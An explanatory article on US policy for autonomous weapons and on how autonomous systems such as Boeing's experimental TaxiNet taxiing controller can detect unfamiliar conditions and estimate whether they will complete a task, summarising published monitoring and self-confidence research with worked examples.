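In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War (the administration's current name for the Secretary of Defense) 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an updated directive and told him to review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that this put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. In mid-August, the Department of War's *DoW Issuances* still listed the version dated 25 January 2023. No successor appears to have been made public in the following months, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to US policy, though a replacement is due.

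The update could affect what basic terms mean. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons. The confusion matters in practice because a weapon's category determines who must review it before it goes into service.

According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Senate's 2026 defence bill would write some of the directive's testing procedures into law. It would also forbid using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment, again without specifying what that involves. Lawmakers ask different kinds of questions from operators. Gallego (2026), a US senator, asked the Pentagon in June what safeguards protect civilians in countries that host US forces, and how it guards against adversaries who manipulate a weapon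 to cause friendly fire. To answer him, the Pentagon would need results from tests against deliberate deception and a record of incidents.

In December 2024 the Pentagon issued more specific test guidance to accompany the directive, a manual on operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. A month earlier, Britain's Ministry of Defence published *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which requires each major defence organisation to appoint a senior officer to answer for its use of AI. Individual units have less guidance. An article on AI targeting on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development website, offers five draft procedures for units because formal doctrine does not yet provide any.

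US programmes may not follow such guidance closely. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten military AI projects for a report published in October 2026. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten had identified risks in operational use, while three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, some of those ten were at an early stage, and the questions concerned a 2021 memo on responsible AI, not the weapons directive. Even so, a project whose officials don't know whether monitoring will take place is unlikely to have decided who will receive the results.

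Understaffing is one likely reason. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the office responsible for this work had filled three of its ten posts, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were unfinished in April.

To speed up decisions on using weapons against drones, the Pentagon issued a memo in September 2026, summarised in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. It tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, and requires approving officials to reuse another service's test results for commanders who face the same threat. Delay can kill people, and repeating an identical test is wasteful, but the threat is only one of the conditions that matter. A gun that performed well against small drones on an empty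 range may have to distinguish them from friendly drones over a busy base.

According to an October letter about the Pentagon's new programme for autonomous warfare, quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems the military buys in quantity. Combat is the most realistic test available, but much will depend on what the buyers count. A buyer who looked only at the Patriot system's record against ballistic missiles in 2003 would have seen nothing wrong. Patriot batteries engaged all nine of the missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the 2005 task force rated eight of the engagements as successes and the other as a probable success.

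### What should reach a commander?

A commander with dozens of autonomous systems can't read every indicator on each one, so someone has to summarise the indicators, usually with a status light that shows green for ready, amber for limited and red for unavailable.

Suppose a battalion has four companies with six drones each, and each company reports green when at least five of its drones can fly. If all four report green, as many as four of the battalion's 24 drones may still be out of action, and those could be the only four with night cameras. A commander who planned a night patrol from these reports would then not discover the problem until dusk. The reports would be accurate, but they cover only how many drones can fly, and the commander needs to know whether the battalion can carry out the patrol.

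Status lights also may not show that units share a weakness. A commander may hold one green unit in reserve for another when the same jammer could disable both. The lights can also be out of date. A unit that turned green at noon and lost its radio link at 12:05 may still show green on the headquarters screen at 1:00, unless the software replaces old readings with "unknown".

During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators inferred too much from an indicator light. The light went out when the control system signalled a relief valve to close, and they took this to mean that the valve had closed. It had stuck open, and the reactor lost cooling water through it for more than two hours.

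The same accident is good evidence for the opposite worry, that people do not take in detailed information when they most need it. The presidential commission that investigated it found that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, with no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Written caveats can fail similarly. If every daily report lists the same twelve conditions, readers will soon stop looking at them, even on the day one changes. Staff may also add caveats to protect themselves, so that a commander who overlooks one gets the blame.

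Neither worry is a reason to ignore the other. Armies already have a procedure that helps with both. US commanders draw up a list of "critical information requirements", the few facts that would alter their decisions, and staff report those at once and leave the rest in the background. For autonomous systems, such a list could name the conditions on which the plan depends. Headquarters might then receive this in place of a green light:

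"The drones can patrol the north road until 14:00. They depend on satellite navigation, which the unit to the east lost at 11:40. Without it, they return to base and leave the road unwatched for 40 minutes."

The message takes a few seconds to read, and staff officers can look up the individual readings if the commander wants them. It omits wind, battery levels and software versions, assuming they are not about to change the decision. That assumption can be wrong, and a commander can't list in advance a condition that nobody has thought of, such as the aircraft's own shadow in the taxiing tests. So operators also need a way to report that a system is behaving oddly even when every listed condition is normal.

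Commanders may soon have less time to review evidence. The Bloomberg report *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, published by NDTV, describes an April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine that anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it. The Pentagon replied that a human remains in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets on its own. Commanders who approve each action can delay it until they have seen the evidence. If they instead monitor actions already under way, they will need the summary early enough to notice a problem and stop the action.

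## How can a system tell that conditions no longer match those it was tested for?

No sensor directly measures whether present conditions match those in the tests, so a system must rely on indirect evidence. Software can compare measured conditions with a written list, compare new inputs with the training data, look for odd behaviour in a learned component, compare one sensor with another, or check that the hardware works. Each check detects only some changes, so a system with only one of them will miss whole classes of failure.

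### TaxiNet and its failures

TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing taxiing system, shows what such checks have to detect. Its neural network uses images from a forward-facing camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and that line.

Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Fremont and colleagues tested the system with VerifAI, a toolkit that generates conditions, runs each one in a flight simulator and records how close the system came to breaking the requirement. Besides the time of day and the weather, they varied the starting point along the runway, the starting distance from the line (up to 8 metres) and the starting angle (up to 30 degrees). A run that starts 8 metres off the line breaks the requirement at once, so they gave the aircraft ten seconds to meet the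 requirement. Boeing did not tell the testers which images it had used for training, so they could not aim their tests at known gaps in the training data.

Apart from dim morning light and the aircraft's own shadow, the main cause of failure was the crossing runway, about 1,450 metres along, where both the centreline and the edge markings disappear. Aircraft that started near the crossing veered off the runway completely. Steep starting angles and large starting distances also contributed to failures.

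The testers then repeated the failed runs with the true distance and angle in place of the network's estimates, and the aircraft met the requirement every time. The controller was therefore sound, and all these failures came from errors in the network's estimates from images. A useful monitor for TaxiNet has to detect those errors without access to the true position.

### Checks of stated conditions

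The simplest monitor compares measurements with the operational design domain. For an aircraft like TaxiNet's, the rules might be "between 9 am and noon, no rain, below 10 metres per second", which a clock, a rain sensor and a speedometer could check. Engineers can read such rules, verify them and have them certified, as Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) note in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. They sorted monitors for learned components into three families (stated conditions, unfamiliar inputs and model behaviour) and tried one of each on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft.

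The researchers' stated conditions for landing were clear daylight, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and a position inside a defined approach cone, with limits on the aircraft's angles. Their monitor could check only the cone and the angles, because the images came without weather records. A condition is useful at run time only if the aircraft has a sensor that can check it. Training data may also fall outside the stated conditions. Only 64% of the 12,212 training images were inside the cone, and the researchers discarded the rest before training.

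Rules also can't cover a condition nobody thought to write down, such as the position of the aircraft's shadow. Engineers could add a rule about the angle of the sun, but only after testing revealed the problem.

### Detecting unfamiliar images with an autoencoder

A monitor can instead learn from examples what normal inputs look like, and flag out-of-distribution inputs, those unlike the training data. One common tool is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) credits Richter and Roy with proposing one as a monitor for a collision-avoidance system. For taxiing, it would work like this:

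1. Engineers collect images from normal operation, such as clear mornings.
2. They train the autoencoder to reduce each image to a short list of numbers and to rebuild the image from that list. The list is too short to hold every pixel, so the network has to exploit regularities, such as the colour of the tarmac and the usual place of the white line.
3. Training reduces the reconstruction error, which is the average squared difference between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones.
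4. During operation, software passes each new camera image through the autoencoder and calculates its reconstruction error.
5. If the error exceeds a threshold, the monitor flags the image as unfamiliar.

Suppose an image has only four pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. The autoencoder might rebuild a morning image of (0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.2) as (0.3, 0.8, 0.7, 0.2), an error of 0.005. It might rebuild a night image of (0.0, 0.1, 0.9, 0.0) as something closer to a morning image, such as (0.2, 0.7, 0.8, 0.2). That error is 0.1125, more than twenty times as large.

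This calculation can be fast enough for use on an aircraft. *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020) reports a related monitor that ran in real time on a taxiing prototype with a moderate amount of computation. That monitor measured how improbable the compressed list was rather than how badly the network rebuilt the image.

As Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) point out in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, an autoencoder learns to rebuild images, and engineers assume it will rebuild unfamiliar ones less accurately. That assumption may be false, since a plain grey image of fog can be easy to rebuild even if the training data contained no fog. The average error also weights every pixel equally, so a row of parked trucks beside the runway could raise it a lot without affecting the steering, while a strip of fresh tar over the centreline could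 mislead the network and hardly change the average.

### Setting the threshold

Engineers could choose the threshold by eye, but conformal calibration ties it to a chosen rate of false alarms. They set aside some normal images that the autoencoder did not learn from, and calculate the reconstruction error of each. For every new image, the monitor then computes

*p* = (number of held-out images with an error at least as large as the new one) ÷ (number of held-out images)

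and warns if *p* is below a chosen level, such as 5%.

Suppose there are 99 held-out images, and the five largest errors among them are 0.021, 0.023, 0.026, 0.030 and 0.041. A new image has an error of 0.022. Four held-out errors are at least that large, so *p* is 4/99, or 4.0%, and the monitor warns. With an error of 0.020, *p* would be 5/99, or 5.1%, and the monitor would not warn. The monitor therefore warns only when a new image's error exceeds the fifth-largest held-out error.

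The guarantee comes from ranking the new image's error among those of the 99 held-out images. If the new image comes from the same conditions as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. The monitor warns only when the error is among the five largest, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%, or less if there are ties. Engineers don't need to know how the errors are distributed, but a 1% rate requires at least 99 held-out images and a 0.1% rate at least 999. The 5% is an average over all the sets of images they might have held out, so the true rate with one particular set of 99 could easily be 3% or 7%.

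This guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. A monitor that gave each image a random score would also raise false alarms 5% of the time, and it would miss 95% of the night images. Calibration only sets the threshold, so detecting unfamiliar images still depends on how well the autoencoder separates them from normal ones.

The ranking argument relies on the data being exchangeable, meaning that every order of the held-out and new images is equally likely. Video frames break this assumption because each frame closely resembles the one before. If the 99 held-out images all came from three taxi runs, they would be little more informative than three independent examples, and a fourth run on an equally clear morning might raise an alarm on almost every frame. The landing researchers had a similar problem with images of the same runway, which were so alike that they put all of each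 runway's images in either the training set or the validation set.

Even with exchangeable data, testing every image from a camera that takes 30 a second would produce an average of 1.5 false alarms a second at the 5% level. Cai and Koutsoukos therefore combine the *p*-values from several images before issuing a warning. They tested this in a driving simulator, where rain misled a network that estimates the distance to an obstacle. Their monitor detected the change in under a second and raised very few false alarms.

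Calibration can also limit missed failures if engineers have examples of failure. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) simulated a taxiing aircraft whose network (not Boeing's) had learned from 40,000 images of clear mornings. Rain, snow or darkness could reduce visibility during the runs. They defined a fault as an error of more than 1.3 metres or 7 degrees, and used 100 runs to collect the autoencoder's score at the first fault.

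Suppose 39 of those runs had a fault, and the engineers set the threshold at the second-lowest of the 39 scores. The score at the first fault of a new run is equally likely to hold any rank among the 40 scores. It falls below the threshold only if it ranks lowest or second-lowest, so the chance of missing the fault is 2 in 40, or 5%. Each run contributes only one score, so the similarity between successive frames doesn't invalidate the calculation.

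In 900 further runs, the rate of missed faults stayed within the guaranteed limit at every setting, and false alarms were close to zero even when that limit was 5%. The aircraft braked when the monitor fired, and over 80% of the runs cut short this way would otherwise have failed. This is a strong result for a monitor calibrated on so few runs, but the calibration runs had the same mix of weather as the test runs. The guarantee weakens as the two mixes diverge, and it would not cover weather that engineers had failed to anticipate, such as snow.

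### Unfamiliar and unsafe are different properties

An input is unfamiliar if it differs from the training data, and unsafe if the system would make a harmful error on it. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that monitors should aim to catch errors, and that unfamiliarity is only a proxy for error. They define a network's scope as the set of inputs on which its answer is correct. A perfect monitor would accept exactly the inputs in that set. Two networks trained on the same images can have different scopes, so they may need different monitors.

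It is also unclear at what point conditions become unfamiliar. Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of small photographs in steps and measured how often a network recognised the objects in them. Its accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%, with no obvious boundary at any step.

The landing study shows that unfamiliar images can still be safe. When the researchers added light random noise to the test images, the monitor for unfamiliar images rejected nearly all of them. The network still found the runway correctly in 68% of the images, so about two-thirds of all images caused false alarms.

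TaxiNet remained unsafe near a runway crossing even after it was trained on many images of the area. Fremont and colleagues retrained the network on a set of images, half of which came from the 400-metre stretch around the crossing. The aircraft then seldom left the runway there, but it still typically strayed several metres from the centreline. A monitor that measured only unfamiliarity would probably not have raised a warning, because the training data now contained many images of that stretch.

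Engineers can train a monitor directly on failures. *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023) describes how researchers computed the starting positions from which TaxiNet, a vision-based controller, would steer an aircraft off the runway. They did this for three runways, two times of day and two cloud conditions, then labelled the images from those positions as anomalies and trained a monitor to recognise them. The monitor learned that one type of image led to failure but that a similar image at night did not, because lit runway lights help TaxiNet estimate the aircraft's position. Such a monitor can only learn from failures that the researchers simulated, so if they never simulated a crooked camera, it has no examples of one.

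### Watching the network's behaviour

A monitor can also examine what the network does with an image. Many networks produce a confidence score with each answer, and low confidence can trigger a warning. Engineers can also train several networks on the same task and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. The monitor can also check for impossible changes in the output. If the estimated distance from the centreline jumps from 0.5 to 4 metres within a tenth of a second, at least one estimate must be wrong, because a taxiing aircraft can't move sideways that fast.

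These checks are weakest when a system reports high confidence in a wrong estimate and the error stays steady. Networks often report too much confidence when they are wrong, and several networks trained on the same images may make the same mistake. A crooked camera could shift every estimate by 2 metres without causing a jump from one estimate to the next.

Values inside the network are another possible source of evidence. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) extracted rules from TaxiNet that link certain patterns of internal activity to errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. Of 11,108 images, 9,125 passed the check. With angles sorted into three bands, the network's output fell in the right band for 70% of all images and 76% of those that passed. For distance, with five bands, the figure rose from 62.4% to 65.8%.

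Those are modest gains. The check caught only about a third of the images with a wrong angle band, and 42% of the images it rejected had the right one (though some of these may have had a wrong distance). The study assumes that the mix of images stays the same over time, so it is evidence that internal checks can catch some ordinary errors, but not that they still work when conditions change.

### Comparing sensors and checking hardware

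A system can detect an error by comparing its estimate with another estimate of the same quantity. An aircraft with a precise satellite receiver and a map could calculate its distance from the centreline without using the camera. If the camera's estimate is 0.5 metres and the receiver's is 5 metres, at least one is wrong. This comparison can expose a camera error whether it comes from a shadow, dusk, a crooked mount or something else.

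But two sensors never agree exactly, and Sinha and colleagues point out that engineers first have to define how large an error counts as a fault. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 metres for the camera and 1.2 metres for the receiver. If the errors are independent, the difference between the two estimates has a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 1.2²), or 1.3 metres. To keep false alarms rare, engineers might set the threshold at three times that, 3.9 metres. If the camera's estimates shifted by 2 metres, enough to take the aircraft past its 1.5-metre limit, a single comparison would miss the fault more than 90% of the time.

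When two sensors disagree, the system can't tell which is wrong. A third allows a majority vote, but the vote is only useful if the sensors fail independently. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical systems, warns that redundant components may share software, communications, calibration or power. They can also share surroundings, so two cameras on the same wing film the same shadow, and two satellite receivers can accept the same false signal and agree on the wrong position.

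Hardware checks cover the machine's own condition, such as its battery voltage, the age of its latest image, and whether a wheel turned as far as the controller commanded. The same survey lists drifting sensors, delays and worn actuators (the motors and brakes that move a machine) among the faults that can invalidate the assumptions behind an action. For example, an aircraft taxiing at 10 metres per second and steering by a one-second-old image has moved 10 metres since the camera took it. Hardware checks are easy to run, and their warnings help a mechanic start diagnosing the fault. But they would not have caught any of TaxiNet's failures in the VerifAI tests, because the simulated hardware was working.

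The table applies four of the checks to problems that affect taxiing aircraft. The entries are inferences from how each check works, not test results.

| Problem | Stated conditions | Unfamiliar images | Network behaviour | Hardware health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dim light in the early morning | Yes, if a rule covers light or time | Yes, if the training images were brighter | Perhaps | No |
| The aircraft's shadow in the afternoon | Only after someone adds a rule | Perhaps, though the shadow may fill little of the image | Perhaps, if the estimates jump | No |
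| A runway crossing | Yes, if a map marks it and a rule excludes it | Perhaps, but not after training on crossings | Perhaps | No |
| A camera knocked out of line | No | Perhaps | Unlikely, if the error is steady | Only with a sensor on the mount |

A separate position source could reveal all four problems once the error grew large enough, but an aircraft with a source that accurate could steer by it and would need the camera less. Many vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to a neural network.

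### The 2026 landing study

Dario and colleagues measured how much each of their three monitors contributes. They trained a small object-detection network on images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. They counted an answer as wrong if the network missed the runway, marked something else, or drew a box that overlapped the true one too little.

One monitor checked the approach cone and the aircraft's angles. Another measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, edge count and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are), and rejected the image if any of the four was extreme compared with the training data. The last monitor compared values inside the network with those recorded during correct detections. In the table, the first three columns of figures are shares of all images, and the last column is calculated from them.

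| Monitor | Wrong and rejected | Wrong but accepted | Right but rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Stated conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar images | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Network behaviour | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

The researchers conclude that the monitors complement each other, since together they removed about half of the wrong answers. But they also rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have removed 41% of the wrong answers. The network's answers were still wrong for 17.7% of the images that passed all three monitors. Only the monitor that checks network behaviour did much better than chance by itself. About 38% of the images it rejected had wrong answers, compared with 22% for each of the other two.

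The ranking changed when the researchers degraded the images with extra brightness, fog, noise and two kinds of blur, each at three strengths. The monitor that checks stated conditions could not detect the change, because the aircraft's recorded position stayed the same. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of the images. The monitor for unfamiliar images rejected every image, while the check on network behaviour let through wrong answers on 76.9% of them. This check relies on values inside the network, which the researchers think makes it sensitive to the same disturbances.

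The monitor for unfamiliar images missed most of the network's errors under a medium blur that imitates frosted glass. The network was wrong on 38.6% of the images, and the monitor accepted wrong answers on 32.7% of them. But it rejected every image under a medium out-of-focus blur. One likely reason it missed the errors is that the frosted blur left all four measured properties within their usual ranges.

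These results support using several kinds of monitor, with one filtering out clearly abnormal images before they reach the network and another checking the network's behaviour afterwards. The network was small and the image monitor was deliberately simple, so better versions might reject fewer good images. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors like theirs still reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

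## How can a system estimate whether it will complete its task?

A system can simulate its task many times before starting and compare the results with what the user needs. During the task, it can check its predictions against events and simulate again if they diverge. The monitors for taxiing and landing addressed a narrower problem, since a crew warned about an unfamiliar image still doesn't know whether the aircraft will reach the end of the taxiway. A delivery robot can also have too little time to arrive, even with perfect sensors and familiar surroundings.

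A system's estimate of whether it will complete its task is called machine self-confidence. It is calculated for a particular task and standard, so it differs from the confidence a language model states in words.

### Five factors

In early work on machine self-confidence, experts had to assign confidence values by hand for each situation a system might meet. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes a framework, Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, that calculates these values from information the system already produces when it plans.

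The framework's running example is a driverless truck that delivers doughnuts while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. Sensors along the roads help the truck estimate where the gang is. A human dispatcher, who doesn't know how the software works, decides whether to send the truck. The software has to turn the dispatcher's request into a goal, predict how the truck and the gang will move, and choose a route. Any of these steps can fail even if the others succeed, so the framework assesses each one separately.

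The framework's August 2025 version gives detailed calculations only for predicted outcome and solver quality. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024) proposed a measure of model quality and tried it on a robot.

| Factor | What it assesses | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Task interpretation (now "alignment with user intent") | Whether the system correctly turned the user's request into a goal | Proposal |
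| Model quality | Whether the system's model of the world predicts what it then observes | Working measure, tested in simulation and on a robot |
| Solver quality | Whether the planning method is good enough for this task | Working measure, tested in simulation |
| Predicted outcome | Whether the plan is likely to meet the user's standard | Working measure, tested in simulation and on a robot |
| Past experience | How the system fared on similar tasks | Proposal |

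In *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*, Israelsen and Ahmed (2022) calculated predicted outcome and solver quality as if the system had understood the user perfectly and had a perfect model of the task. A high score for predicted outcome therefore means only that the plan should work if the goal and the model are right.

### Scoring the predicted outcome

Suppose a robot has to cross a warehouse within 60 seconds. Its software simulates the trip four times, with random variations in speed and steering, and the trips take 45, 50, 58 and 72 seconds. The first three beat the limit by 15, 10 and 2 seconds, for a total of 27 seconds. The last misses it by 12 seconds.

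Spread over the four runs, the average margin is 6.75 seconds and the average shortfall is 3. Analysts of investment returns call these the upper and lower partial moments, and compare them by dividing one by the other, which here gives 2.25. That ratio has no upper limit and becomes infinite if no run misses. Israelsen and colleagues convert it to a scale from −1 to 1, which in its simplest form is

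score = (margin − shortfall) ÷ (margin + shortfall) = (27 − 12) ÷ (27 + 12) = 0.38

Totals give the same score as averages because the number of runs cancels out. The score is 1 if no run misses the limit, −1 if none beats it, and 0 if the total margin equals the total shortfall.

Whether the score is positive depends only on the average run time, which here is 56.25 seconds, 3.75 seconds under the limit. How far the score is from zero also depends on how much the run times vary. Four runs of 56, 56, 56 and 57 seconds have the same average but would score 1, because none of them is late.

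A simpler measure is the share of runs that finish on time, which is 75%. If the slowest trip took 120 seconds instead of 72, that share would stay the same, but the score would fall to −0.38. The score is more useful when every extra second of delay does more harm. If the robot has to catch a lift that leaves after 60 seconds, missing it by a minute is no worse than missing it by 12 seconds, so counting on-time runs is better. The framework can do this by giving each success and each failure a weight of 1, which makes the score (3 − 1) ÷ (3 + 1), or 0.5, whether the slowest trip takes 72 or 120 seconds.

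Users can also vary the standard. The original four trips score −0.71 against a limit of 50 seconds and 0.93 against a limit of 70 seconds. A dispatcher who saw all three scores could promise delivery within 70 seconds and decline to promise it within 50.

Two trips of 59 and 61 seconds score 0, and so do two trips of 20 and 100 seconds, although the second pair is far less predictable. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest variants that give large deviations more weight. A perfect score also doesn't show how close the runs came to failing, since four trips of 59 seconds score 1, just like four trips of 20 seconds. A perfect score is also weak evidence when the system has simulated only a few runs. If the true chance of being late is 10%, ten simulated runs will all finish on time about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and the robot will report complete confidence.

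### Why the planner's own score is not enough

Planning software usually has its own scoring system. The truck's software represents its task as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one situation to another, and a numerical reward for each step. The truck loses 100 points for every step on the road and 1,000 if the gang catches it, and gains 1,000 for reaching its destination. The planner looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward.

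That expected total is a poor measure of confidence because it averages good and bad results together. An average of zero could come from a truck that always scores zero or from one that either delivers quickly or loses its cargo. The points are also arbitrary. Engineers adjust them until the truck behaves sensibly, and doubling them all would double the total without changing the truck's route. The outcome score separates successes from failures, using a standard that someone outside the planner has chosen. For the truck, a standard of zero points means reaching the destination within ten steps without being caught.

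Israelsen and colleagues gave the truck the best possible policy for one road network and simulated 10,000 deliveries. The gang caught the truck slightly more often than the truck got through, so the score was negative. Because no policy could have done better, the low score reflected the difficulty of the task. In another network, where the truck could not reach its destination without being caught, the score was −1. The score rose as networks had more escape routes.

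A low score can also come from bad planning, which solver quality is meant to detect. Finding the best policy usually takes too long on a vehicle, so the truck would use a faster planner that looks only some steps ahead. Solver quality compares this planner with a "trusted" one that has more computing time. The trusted planner is also too slow to run on the truck, so neural networks trained on its results from 341 random road networks predict the rewards it would earn on others. The truck can then compare its own simulated rewards with that prediction. The result runs from 0 to 2, and 1 means the two planners do equally well.

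On a network of 13 intersections, planners that looked 6 to 10 steps ahead matched the trusted planner, which looked 9 ahead. On a network of 45 intersections, where the trusted planner looked 25 steps ahead, planners that looked 7 or 10 ahead did very badly. Tests on the small network alone would have given a designer no reason to expect this. But a planner that looked only one step ahead scored 0.83 on the large network. The researchers suggest that the planners that looked 7 or 10 steps ahead detected enough danger to hesitate and lost points by loitering, while the one-step planner kept driving.

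More foresight is therefore not always better, which is a good reason to measure solver quality instead of inferring it from computing time. But the measure is relative to a trusted planner, so a score of 1 would not reassure the dispatcher on a network where that planner also fails.

### The surprise index

All these calculations can take place before the truck leaves, but their results can go out of date as soon as something changes on the road. Simulating the whole task again every second would keep them current but could take more computing power than the robot has. Conlon and colleagues therefore use a quick check to decide when a new simulation is worthwhile.

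The check is the surprise index. It adds up the probabilities of all the outcomes that the model considered less likely than the one that occurred. Suppose a robot's model predicts how far the robot will have travelled after ten seconds:

| Distance travelled | Predicted probability | Surprise index if it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 metres | 0.60 | 0.25 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.40 |
| 3 metres | 0.25 | 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 |
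| 2 metres | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| None | 0.05 | 0 |

A lower index means a more surprising observation. If the robot has travelled 3 metres, less likely results had a combined probability of only 15%, so the observation is somewhat unexpected. If it hasn't moved, no result on the list was less likely, so the index is 0.

With only four outcomes, even the most likely one scores 0.40. For a continuous quantity such as position, the index can reach 1. Conlon and colleagues describe each predicted coordinate by a normal distribution (a bell curve), so the index is the probability of a value at least as far from the prediction as the robot's actual coordinate. It is 1 at the centre of the curve, 0.32 at one standard deviation and about 0.05 at two. The system calculates an index for each quantity its designers chose to monitor and uses the lowest as its measure of model quality.

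### Predict, observe and reassess

The algorithm of Conlon and colleagues, Event-Triggered Generalized Outcome Assessment, combines the surprise index with the outcome score:

1. Before starting, the robot simulates the task several times. It stores the predicted positions for each moment, calculates the outcome score and reports it to the supervisor.
2. During the task, it compares its measured position with the prediction for that moment and calculates the surprise index.
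3. If the index is above a threshold, the robot carries on and keeps its earlier score.
4. If the index is below the threshold, the robot simulates the rest of the task from its present position, using everything it now knows about its surroundings. It stores the new predictions and reports a new score.

Keeping the surprise index separate from the score makes sense because a surprise, like an unfamiliar image, can be harmless. If an unexpectedly smooth floor puts a robot ahead of schedule, the surprise index rises, but the new simulation should also raise the robot's score. A supervisor who saw only the surprise index might take over unnecessarily.

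The threshold sets how often the robot reassesses. Even if the predictions are exactly right, the index for one continuous quantity will fall below 0.05 in 5% of checks. With three independent quantities, the lowest index will fall below 0.05 in about 14% of checks (1 − 0.95³), or eight or nine times a minute if the robot checks once per second. Wider predictions reduce these needless reassessments but delay the necessary ones. The simulations that compared thresholds used a minimum prediction variance of 1, so a robot would have to be almost 2 metres from its predicted position before the index fell below 0.05.

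### What the trials found

The most direct evidence that reassessment helps a robot succeed is from an earlier simulation. In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023), a robot had to deliver supplies to any one of three places on a grid with craters and patches of dust. The robot chose the place with the highest outcome score. It compared the number of craters and dust patches in view with the number it expected, so it could react before driving into one.

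The robot attempted 100 deliveries with each method. When the obstacles stayed in place, scoring the three places once at the start worked as well as reassessing them, and both beat a random choice. When the obstacles moved after ten time steps, reassessing led to significantly more completed deliveries than either other method. In further runs, the reassessing robot's confidence fell when obstacles appeared and rose when they disappeared.

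These conditions were favourable because the robot's model was a copy of the simulated world, including its rules of motion, and lacked only the obstacles the robot had not yet seen. A physical robot would not have an exact model of its wheels and the floor.

In the 2024 study, Conlon and colleagues also used a real robot, a small four-wheeled Clearpath Jackal, with a simulator as its model of the world. The robot followed a fixed route that crossed difficult ground or ran into an obstacle, and the researchers varied whether the model included the difficulty. In simulation, the difficult ground was an area that halved the robot's speed and made it erratic, and the obstacle was a wall. In the laboratory, they used sandbags for the difficult ground and a large cardboard box for the obstacle. The table shows the average model quality over 20 runs of each kind.

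| Condition | Simulated robot | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult ground, included in the model | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Difficult ground, missing from the model | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Blocked path, missing from the model | 0.08 | 0.26 |

The first two rows are the most informative because the ground was equally difficult in both and only the robot's knowledge differed. The measure responded to errors in the robot's model, as intended, and not just to difficult ground. It responded much less to sandbags than to the simulated patch, so a threshold that works in a simulator may need adjusting for a real robot.

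The researchers then tried seven thresholds from 0 to 1 in simulation, on a route with both a difficult patch and a wall. Higher thresholds made the robot reassess more often, which made its reported scores more accurate but took up more of its time. A surprise check took about 0.003 seconds, while a reassessment, which ran a detailed simulator ten times, took about 46 seconds. The robot had 60 seconds to finish the route, not counting time spent reassessing. If that time had counted, a single reassessment would have used most of the limit. The researchers concluded that a threshold close to zero was a good compromise for this task, and that a Mars rover might justify a more sensitive one than a food delivery robot.

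"Accurate" here means close to the scores the robot would have reported had it reassessed at every step. The trial is good evidence that occasional reassessment can approximate constant reassessment with less computation. It did not measure whether a given score, such as 0.8, corresponds to a particular success rate.

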